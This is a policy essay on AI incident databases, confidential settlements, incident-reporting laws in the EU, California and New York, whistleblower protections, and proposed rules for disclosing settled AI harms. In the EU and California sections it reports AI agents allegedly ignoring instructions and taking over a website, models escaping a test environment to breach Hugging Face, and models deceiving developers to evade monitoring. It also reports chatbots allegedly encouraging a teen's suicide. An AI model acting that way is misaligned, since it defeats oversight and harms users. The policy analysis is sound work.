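The OECD's monitor has at least three separate entries on Setzer's death: *AI Companions Linked to Teen's Suicide Raise Mental Health Concerns* (2024), *14-Year-Old’s Suicide Linked to Character.AI Chatbot* (2024) and *AI Chatbot Conversations Linked to Teen Suicide in the US* (2025). A fourth, *AI Chatbot Encourages Suicide, Prompting Parental Outcry Over Online Safety* (2026), does not name him but is apparently also about his death.

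The OECD's software adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to appear as a separate event. That may work for a crash that drops out of the news within a week, but a prominent lawsuit can generate new entries for years, because it makes news when the plaintiffs file it, when a judge rules, when it settles and whenever legislators mention it.

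The summaries can also present allegations as facts. According to the 2026 entry, which does not use the word "allegedly", the chatbot "encouraged him to take his own life". If the boy is Setzer, that claim settled before any jury heard it. The OECD labels the summary as AI-generated and does not verify the news articles behind it, but someone searching the monitor may not notice the warning.

Human editors avoid some of these problems by filing later coverage under the original incident and qualifying disputed claims, but their entries still overlap. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 951*, about Character.AI bots that allegedly posed as licensed therapists, draws on Setzer's case and that of a teenager in Texas, both of which have their own entries. The editors disclose the overlap in a note. The alleged impersonation is arguably a different failure that merits its own entry, but anyone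 adding up victims across the entries would count both boys twice.

Atherton and McGregor warn researchers not to treat incident counts as safety rates without knowing how much people use each system. Settlements can distort the counts further, because a company that pays victims before they sue may have fewer entries than a competitor that fights its cases in public, even if its own product is more dangerous.

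### Companies rarely fill the gaps

The AI Incident Database's editors knew that press reports lacked technical detail. In 2023 they began tagging official responses from companies, hoping that developers would explain what had gone wrong and what they had changed.

*From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) sorts all 962 incidents in the March 2025 data by who built the system, who used it and whom it harmed, then examines the 638 reports attached to the 48 incidents with a tagged response. Of the 163 reports that editors had tagged as responses, only five were official statements by a developer or deployer (the organisation that puts a system to use), and none seemed to have come to the database directly from a company. The others mostly contained comments that journalists or regulators had obtained, or reactions from victims, campaigners and legislators.

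The site marks the entries for both settled cases as "Responded", but the tagged responses are two Washington Post articles about Huang's crash and a New York Post article about the Setzer lawsuit.

Other developers could learn little even from the official statements, which included Microsoft's blog post about Tay, a chatbot that had posted racist messages, and a report by the maker of a security robot that had collided with a 16-month-old boy. Richards and colleagues found that the companies promised to learn but did not say what they had learned or what they would do differently. In a note in the AI Incident Database, the editors pointed out a similar gap in Facebook's statement about The BL, a network that had used Facebook to manipulate people. They credited the company with describing in detail the accounts and pages it had removed, but observed that it had not explained how it would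 prevent a recurrence.

Richards and colleagues also studied who takes responsibility after AI harms someone. One organisation had both built and deployed the system in almost 45% of all incidents, but in only 33% of those with a response. Incidents with no known developer or deployer, mostly deepfakes, made up 9.4% of the database but 29% of the incidents with a response. The researchers conclude that an identifiable culprit does not make accountability more likely.

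That conclusion rests on 48 incidents and a very loose definition of a response. When nobody knows who made a deepfake, a parent's campaign for a new law may count as the response, so the figures partly compare public anger with companies' failure to respond publicly. The finding about technical detail is much firmer, because the researchers read every tagged report and found almost no official explanations.

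### Definitions, near misses and causes

Sidhu and colleagues reviewed the databases' definitions, classification schemes and reporting rules, but did not measure how accurate the entries were. They found that the databases differ on whether an event must have caused harm, which makes their totals hard to compare. It is also unclear whether repeated failures of one model should count as one incident or several. The AI Incident Database hosts several classification schemes because reasonable people may disagree on how to classify an incident, but nobody has applied any of them to the whole database.

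One of those schemes records the technical cause of a failure and marks it as "known" or "potential". These labels make the uncertainty clear, but most press reports give an analyst little basis for choosing a cause. Sidhu and colleagues describe an attempt to use language models to infer possible causes from incident reports. Developers might use such a list to decide what to test, but it could not show which version of Character.AI's model Setzer was using, because the company never published that information.

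Near misses are scarce because news outlets seldom report them and because the AI Incident Database requires that something outside the system prevented the harm. A robot's dangerous movement qualifies if a worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects its own fault and shuts down. This rule excludes many events in which a safeguard worked as intended, but other developers could learn a lot from those in which it worked only just in time.

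Companies have records of many failures that never reach the news. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people reported 38.3% of the incidents and automated monitors detected the rest. A public database built from news can't use such records unless a company shares them.

### Have developers used the entries?

There seems to be no public example of a developer changing a system because of an entry in one of these databases. Developers may have made such changes without disclosing them, since a company has little reason to announce that a report about a rival's system led it to find a fault in its own.

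McGregor described how developers might use an incident database. A product manager designing a recommendation system for children could read that YouTube Kids had suggested unsuitable videos, and add safeguards before launch. An engineer working on a self-driving car could learn that a Chinese camera system had accused a woman of jaywalking after detecting her picture on the side of a bus. The engineer could then test whether the car mistakes pictures of people for pedestrians. Neither lesson requires source code or logs, so even an entry with little technical detail can suggest a useful test.

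Those examples were only illustrations, however. Before the launch, McGregor had requests to collaborate from large accounting firms, consultancies, law firms and academics, but he mentioned none from AI developers. Researchers have since used the entries to classify software bugs and other technical failures. Using the database in a university machine learning course made students more aware of AI harms and more concerned about them. These uses are beneficial, but none of them involves fixing a product.

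Richards and colleagues accept that the database has fallen short of its original purpose. They contrast it with a 2022 study of the death of Elaine Herzberg, the first pedestrian killed by a self-driving car. The study identified 24 sources of risk from public reports, but it could draw on official investigations, which most incidents in the database lack.

### Patterns that no settlement hides

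The databases are better at showing that a failure keeps happening. Richards and colleagues found 41 incidents in which Tesla crashes harmed users, including several collisions with emergency vehicles. The pattern would have been visible even if each family had settled separately and in secret. John Sand had to search court records in a law library to connect the lawsuits over Yamaha's Rhino, but a parent worried about a chatbot can now do a similar search at home in a few minutes.

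The entries can also help people write rules. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology have used them to work out what information is needed to compare different AI harms. After students at a New Jersey high school allegedly circulated fake nude images of their classmates, Richards and colleagues used the 21 tagged responses to trace what the parents, the school and the police did, and which legislators promised new laws. The families and the press created the pressure for those laws, but the entry preserves a record that legislators elsewhere can study.

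A pattern in the database may still reflect who was looking for incidents. Atherton and McGregor expect the collection to overrepresent wealthy countries, prominent companies, spectacular events and English-language news, and to miss harms inside private organisations. A few people have submitted hundreds of reports each. One told Richards and colleagues that they stop looking for articles on an incident when new ones add nothing interesting or when they run out of time. Seven incidents concern police use of ShotSpotter, a gunfire-locating system, and Richards and colleagues suspect that this partly reflects the interests of a small group of editors.

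So 41 incidents are a good reason to investigate Tesla's software, but they do not show that Teslas crash more often than other cars.

Better sources would improve the entries. The OECD plans to accept open submissions and to add court rulings and regulators' decisions. A ruling or decision could replace an allegation with an established cause, if the case lasts long enough to produce one.

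## What AI incident laws require, and how settled claims could be covered

A legislature can require a company to explain a failure, which the editors of an incident database cannot do. By July 2025 only China and the European Union had required incident reports on general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California and New York have since passed similar laws. The duties in the EU and the two states apply whether or not anyone sues, so an NDA with a victim's family would not remove them. But they mostly cover failures other than the crashes and suicides over which companies have settled claims.

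| Law | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A serious incident involving a high-risk AI system | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure | A national authority or the EU's AI Office | Applies on paper, but the rules defining "high-risk" do not apply yet |
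| EU AI Act, Article 55 | A serious incident involving one of the most capable general-purpose models | "Without undue delay" | The AI Office | In force |
| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days; 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | The state's Office of Emergency Services; in the 24-hour case, an appropriate authority | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same as in California | 72 hours | The Department of Financial Services | Starts January 1, 2027 |

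### Europe's rule for high-risk systems

Under the AI Act, an incident is serious if an AI system directly or indirectly causes a death, serious harm to someone's health, serious damage to property or the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights. *Article 73* on artificialintelligenceact.eu requires the provider, usually the developer, to report as soon as it finds a reasonable likelihood that its system caused the harm. If someone has died, the provider must report as soon as it suspects that its system was the cause. It can send an incomplete report first and finish it later.

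The provider must then investigate and correct the fault. Until it has told the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025) describes draft European Commission guidance with examples of such changes, including overwriting datasets and modifying log files. This restriction resembles the aviation rule that an operator must preserve the wreckage. It would help preserve software that a company might otherwise replace before anyone could test it.

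No company has to file such a report yet. Article 73 kept its original starting date of August 2, 2026, but in July the EU postponed the rules that define high-risk systems. According to Holistic AI's *Article 113*, those rules will apply from December 2, 2027 to listed uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products. The law firm Pinsent Masons therefore counts incident reporting among the delayed duties. Even after those dates, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) exempts systems already on the market until their design changes significantly.

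The European Commission says Article 73 should help to build public trust, but the article does not require anyone to publish the incident reports. National authorities must pass them to the Commission, and another article of the Act requires officials to protect trade secrets and source code. When one company makes both a high-risk system and the general-purpose model behind it, the reports will usually go to the Commission's AI Office, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. The AI Office must publish its decisions against companies and the commitments it makes binding on them. A rival developer would therefore learn something from an incident that ended in such a decision, but might learn nothing from other incidents.

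### Europe's rule for the most capable models

Article 55 of the EU AI Act, which already applies, covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. Their providers must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office with possible corrective measures, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, adds deadlines. These are five days for a cybersecurity breach and fifteen for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

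The wiki incident shows how little outsiders may learn from such a report. In May 2026, thousands of OpenAI's agents allegedly ignored their instructions and took control of a German website, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026). In September, a Commission spokesman confirmed that OpenAI had sent a report but did not say when it had arrived or which provision required it. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that any provision did, because nobody was hurt and the wiki was dormant. OpenAI may have filed because it thought doing so was wise. But other developers cannot read the report, so they depend on what OpenAI and journalists choose to publish.

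According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, OpenAI did not formally report another security incident, known as RubyGems, although the AI Office knew about it and was in touch with the company. The Act does not make clear how severe such an incident must be to require a report.

In a third case, in July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into part of Hugging Face's systems. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI had to report the breach, but that future incidents may fall outside the duty to report. TNW points out that Article 55 of the AI Act applies once a model is on the market, while OpenAI blamed the breach mainly on a research model it had never released.

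The Act also does not mention near misses. Hennis found them in three places in the code of practice, where they are a reason for a company to reassess its own risks. The code does not require the company to tell anyone else about them.

### California and New York

SB 53, which California passed in September 2025, applies to developers of frontier models, meaning those trained with a very large amount of computing power. Sidhu and colleagues quote its definition of a critical safety incident, which covers four events:

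- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), changes them or steals them, and a death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and a death or injury results; or
- a model deceives its developer to evade controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and materially increases a catastrophic risk.

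The statute uses "catastrophic" only for risks such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The deception clause applies even when nobody is harmed, so it covers some near misses that a European company would not have to report. But the Hugging Face breach may not qualify, because it injured nobody and happened during an internal evaluation of the models' hacking skills. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) argues that the breach shows a need for better rules on sharing information.

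The public cannot read the reports California receives, because SB 53 exempts them from the state's public records law. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary of anonymised and aggregated incidents. The summary could show, for example, that models had deceived their developers three times in a year, but an engineer would also need to know how the models did it.

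New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, whose final text Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March 2026, uses California's definition. An earlier version covered harm on the scale of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* notes that developers will have 72 hours to report, compared with 15 days in California. Hochul had proposed starting the reporting period when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, according to a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). A slow internal inquiry could then postpone the deadline. The Department of Financial Services will have broad power to write rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*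 (2026), and could use it to prevent such delays.

According to IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk, the New York form will require the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. This list does not include the software version, the cause or the repair. Governor Hochul's office has promised annual reports from the new body that will receive the forms. New York's freedom of information law lets agencies withhold trade secrets.

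Members of the public will be able to report too, but victims cannot sue under the Act. The state attorney general enforces it, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from $10 million and $30 million in the original version, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. California's limit is $1 million per violation. These are small sums for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which have the heaviest duties under both laws. By contrast, Honda was fined $70 million for failing to report deaths, injuries and warranty claims to NHTSA, and the Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover.

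### Two deaths under these laws

Suppose a 15-year-old dies by suicide after months of conversations with a chatbot, and before the family sues, the company pays them to stay silent. We can compare this with the earlier example, in which a car kills a cyclist while its driver-assistance system is running.

| Rule | The teenager's suicide | The cyclist's death |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Probably not reportable, even after 2027 | Not reportable |
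| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Unclear | Almost certainly not reportable |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Almost certainly not reportable | Almost certainly not reportable |
| California's companion chatbot law | Not reportable as an individual death | Does not apply |
| NHTSA's crash order | Does not apply | Reportable within five days |

The cyclist's death falls outside Article 73 because the AI Act leaves cars to European vehicle law. It falls outside the two state laws because a driver-assistance system is not a frontier model and one death does not count as a catastrophe under those laws. NHTSA's order, an older rule for vehicles, is the only rule in the table that clearly requires a report of either death.

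Article 73 would probably not apply to the teenager's case, because the AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes recruitment, credit scoring and policing but not companionship. If it did apply, the Commission's draft guidance would help the family, because it counts a serious psychological condition as serious harm and includes cases where an AI system contributes to the harm indirectly, through a human decision. But Freshfields notes that this guidance does not cover Article 55.

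Under Article 55, whether the company had to report the death would depend partly on the model. OpenAI's most capable models are covered, but a smaller company's own model might not be. The company would also have to judge whether its chatbot had led to the death, and a company about to settle without admitting liability has an obvious incentive to conclude that it had not. To reduce that incentive, the code of practice states that a report "is not an admission of wrongdoing".

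In California and New York, it seems strained to call a chatbot out of control because it encourages suicide against its maker's rules, though the family's lawyer might argue this. The company was running the chatbot on its servers and could have changed it or switched it off at any time. The 24-hour rule does not help either, because it applies only when a critical safety incident puts someone in imminent danger, not whenever a user may be about to die.

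California has a separate law on companion chatbots, SB 243, in force since January 2026. It requires operators to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, and lets people sue if a violation injures them. As passed, it also requires operators to submit annual reports to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention starting in July 2027, and the office will publish them. Each report must describe the operator's protocols and give the number of times its chatbot referred users to a crisis service.

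That number covers only the times the safeguard worked. If the chatbot missed every sign that the teenager was in danger, his death would add nothing to the total, and a company with a poor filter could report fewer referrals than a company with a good one. A count of the deaths and serious injuries that families told the company about would be more useful. New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, also requires crisis referrals but does not require companies to report deaths.

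So if the company and the family settled before anyone filed a complaint, none of these American laws would require the company to report the boy's death to a public official.

### What employees may say

The engineers who built the chatbot may know why it failed, but an employment NDA can keep them quiet too. A non-disparagement clause forbids even criticism that reveals no secret.

OpenAI's agreements with departing staff contained both until 2024. AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by a group that supports AI whistleblowers, describes terms that barred former employees for life from criticising the company or mentioning the agreement. Those who refused to sign risked losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance and safety, refused, risking equity worth about $1.7 million to $2 million, or roughly 85% of his family's net worth.

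Journalists at Vox revealed the terms in May 2024. OpenAI then said it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and never would. It removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit agreement and released former staff from it, except where the promise was mutual. More than 500 people may have signed. Anthropic had similar clauses in its severance agreements. It began removing them that June and said it would not enforce the old ones.

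Neither change ended ordinary confidentiality. Kokotajlo was still bound by the agreement he signed when he joined OpenAI, so he could criticise the company but not freely disclose what he had learned there. That limit is reasonable for most trade secrets, but the cause of a dangerous failure may also be a trade secret.

In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that OpenAI's agreements broke federal whistleblower law. The SEC has not announced any action. SB 53 now forbids frontier developers to stop employees from reporting a catastrophic danger or a violation of the Act to the state attorney general or federal authorities, but it protects only staff whose job is to assess or manage critical safety risks. An engineer who knew that a self-harm filter was failing would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects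 reports of illegal conduct and might not cover a filter that is dangerous but legal.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect more people. It would make NDAs unenforceable against employees who report AI dangers in good faith, and let them take retaliation claims to federal court instead of arbitration. Remedies would include double back pay. According to AIWI, the bill is still before Congress.

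Carmakers' employees already have stronger federal protection. NHTSA can also pay them a share of the penalties that result from their information, and in 2021 it awarded more than $24 million to a former Hyundai engineer who reported engine defects. Rewarding AI engineers in the same way would require a regulator with similar powers to impose penalties.

Three broader federal proposals were also before Congress in early December 2026: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft. In *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), the news site Transformer reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. Their main measures cover model testing and release, not private settlements. The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. That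 could lead to more claims, and therefore more confidential settlements, unless Congress also limited the secrecy. None of the three would override stronger state laws, so states could still act first.

### Five designs for settled claims

Legislators could cover settled claims in at least five ways, and most of these have a precedent in another field.

| Design | Information gained | Main cost | Likely evasion |
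|---|---|---|---|
| Void clauses that bar talking to regulators | A regulator can hear from the people who hold the evidence | The regulator's time | Making lawyers return or destroy their documents |
| Keep only the sum and the victim's identity secret | The public can hear the victim's account | Less bargaining power for some victims | Choosing another state's law, or relying on victims not to know their rights |
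| Require a notice after a set number of settlements | A regulator sees a pattern | Companies may fight claims they would have paid | Dividing claims among software versions |
| Deposit technical findings with a neutral body | Other developers can learn the cause and the repair | Expert staff, secure storage and privacy checks | Settling before anyone has written any findings |
| Protect reports from use in court | More candour, especially about near misses | Victims lose some evidence | Putting damaging analysis only in the protected report |

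### Freeing the victim to speak

The SEC already enforces the first design in finance. Since 2011 its rules have forbidden anyone to use a confidentiality agreement to stop people from reporting possible violations to it. In January 2024 J.P. Morgan's brokerage business paid $18 million over agreements it made with clients when settling their complaints. The agreements let the clients answer the SEC's questions but not approach the agency themselves. The clauses that barred some Texas patients from complaining to the medical board did similar harm.

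For AI injuries, the rule would have to cover protective orders as well as settlements, so that the widow's lawyers could hand over the test results. Protective orders commonly require lawyers to return or destroy the other side's documents when the case ends, but a law could make the company keep a copy for several years so that the regulator could still ask for it. For chatbots, the law would also have to name the regulator, perhaps the state attorney general, because no agency has the role that NHTSA has for cars.

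If no one can sign away the right to report, a company gains nothing by paying a victim to stay silent, because it cannot enforce the promise. This answers an objection companies may raise, that victims could threaten to go to the regulator unless they receive more money. A more serious weakness is that the rule allows people to report but does not require them to. The lawyers who noticed the pattern in Firestone's tyres told NHTSA nothing for four years, even though no NDA prevented them.

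The second design, which keeps only the settlement amount and the victim's identity secret, follows California's STAND Act on harassment. It would reveal more about chatbots than about cars, because the teenager's parents may have his conversations and could show the relevant passages to a journalist, a researcher or another developer. The company's internal documents would stay under the protective order in both cases.

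Many grieving parents would rather say nothing, and they still could, because the law would only stop the company from enforcing their silence. But they would probably lose the extra money a company pays for silence when it fears further claims. Harassment cases in Los Angeles mostly seem to have kept settling under such a rule, though cases over software faults may not. The law should also cover claims that settle before anyone sues, which the STAND Act does not.

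### Counting settlements

A requirement to give notice after a set number of settlements would not depend on anyone's willingness to speak. The existing three-lawsuit rule for consumer products could serve as a template, but it counts suits over a "particular model" of a product, which would work poorly for software. Suppose a company replaces its chatbot's model every three months and settles two claims over each version. After a year it has settled eight claims, but no version has reached three. A rule for AI should count claims by product and type of failure, across all versions, over a rolling period. It should also count claims that are arbitrated or settled before a lawsuit, since companies would otherwise have a reason to steer claims toward arbitration or early settlement.

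If a company has to report only after its third settlement, and settlements come four months apart, it will report eight months after the first, and more people may be hurt in the meantime. For deaths, it would make sense to require a notice after the first settlement.

Companies would object that a settlement proves nothing, since they sometimes settle to avoid the cost of a trial. The form could let them deny fault, as the consumer rule does. A more serious objection is that reporting could discourage settlements. After the National Practitioner Data Bank was created, doctors and insurers seem to have become less willing to settle small malpractice claims. If the AI rule covered only deaths and serious injuries, a notice would matter less relative to the size of the claim. A company might still fight its first such case to avoid an inquiry by the regulator, and the family would have to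 wait longer for a resolution.

A notice would give the regulator a reason to investigate, but like New York's four-item form, it would not explain the failure.

### Depositing the findings

Only the fourth design is meant to identify the cause of a failure directly. When a case over a death or serious injury settled, the company would send a neutral body the software version, the relevant logs, both sides' expert reports, and a signed statement of what went wrong and what it changed. The body would check the statement against the logs and, where possible, run the preserved version in similar conditions. The plaintiff's expert could comment. The body would then remove personal details and trade secrets, privately warn other developers whose products might share the fault, and publish a short account once they had had time to fix it.

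The body could be a government agency, a university laboratory or the kind of trusted third party that Avin and colleagues proposed. Anaesthetists learned from closed malpractice files in much the same way. Reviewing the cases would be expensive, because each might need engineers, a lawyer and, in some chatbot cases, someone qualified to read the conversations of a teenager who died. A fee on each deposit could pay for the reviews, but a high fee would give small developers another reason to fight or hide claims.

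A company could most easily avoid the rule by settling before anyone had found anything. Uber settled with Elaine Herzberg's family within two weeks, too soon for an expert working for the family to have written a report. A company's own duty to investigate must therefore continue after the settlement, as it would under Article 73. The company might still write a vague or false statement. Cruise left the dragging of a pedestrian out of its report, and officials found out because there was a video. The neutral body would therefore need access to the logs to check the company's statement, and the penalty for a false statement would have to be high enough to matter to a large company.

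Developers will object that the deposit exposes their most valuable secrets. The neutral body would need strict security, and its published account could leave out code and training methods while still letting other engineers learn what to test. Some secrets would still be at more risk than in a company's own files, and a legislature would have to decide that the safety benefit was worth the added risk.

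### Keeping reports out of court

A frank statement of cause would be valuable evidence for the next family that sued, so the company's lawyers would try to make it as uninformative as possible. The fifth design addresses this by barring the use of the report in a lawsuit. This protects the company more than the European code's promise that a report is not an admission, because under that promise alone, an American lawyer who obtained the report could still try to show it to a jury. Eight states' lawsuits against OpenAI already rely on the company's own account of the Hugging Face incident.

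As in aviation, the law should protect the analysis in an incident report but not the underlying facts. Otherwise, victims' lawyers would object, a company could hide its worst evidence by putting it in a protected report. Analysis that the company wrote for its own use before the incident report should remain available in discovery.

Exchanging protection for candour is easiest to justify for near misses, because there is no victim to lose anything and companies can otherwise keep the incidents to themselves. When a law already requires a company to report a death, the company must do so with or without protection, and the family gives up something in return for candour that nobody can guarantee. A legislature could try the exchange on near misses first and extend it to deaths only if the reports proved useful.

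### Who could pass these rules

A state can void clauses in settlement contracts, but it has less control over protective orders in federal courts, as the 1992 ruling on Florida's sunshine law showed. Opening or depositing discovery documents from federal cases, such as Megan Garcia's, would probably require Congress, a change to the federal rules, or judges willing to write the exception into their orders. A state could more easily require the company to report what its own engineers know, because that information does not come from the other side's documents and the duty would apply whether the claim ended in state court, federal court or arbitration.
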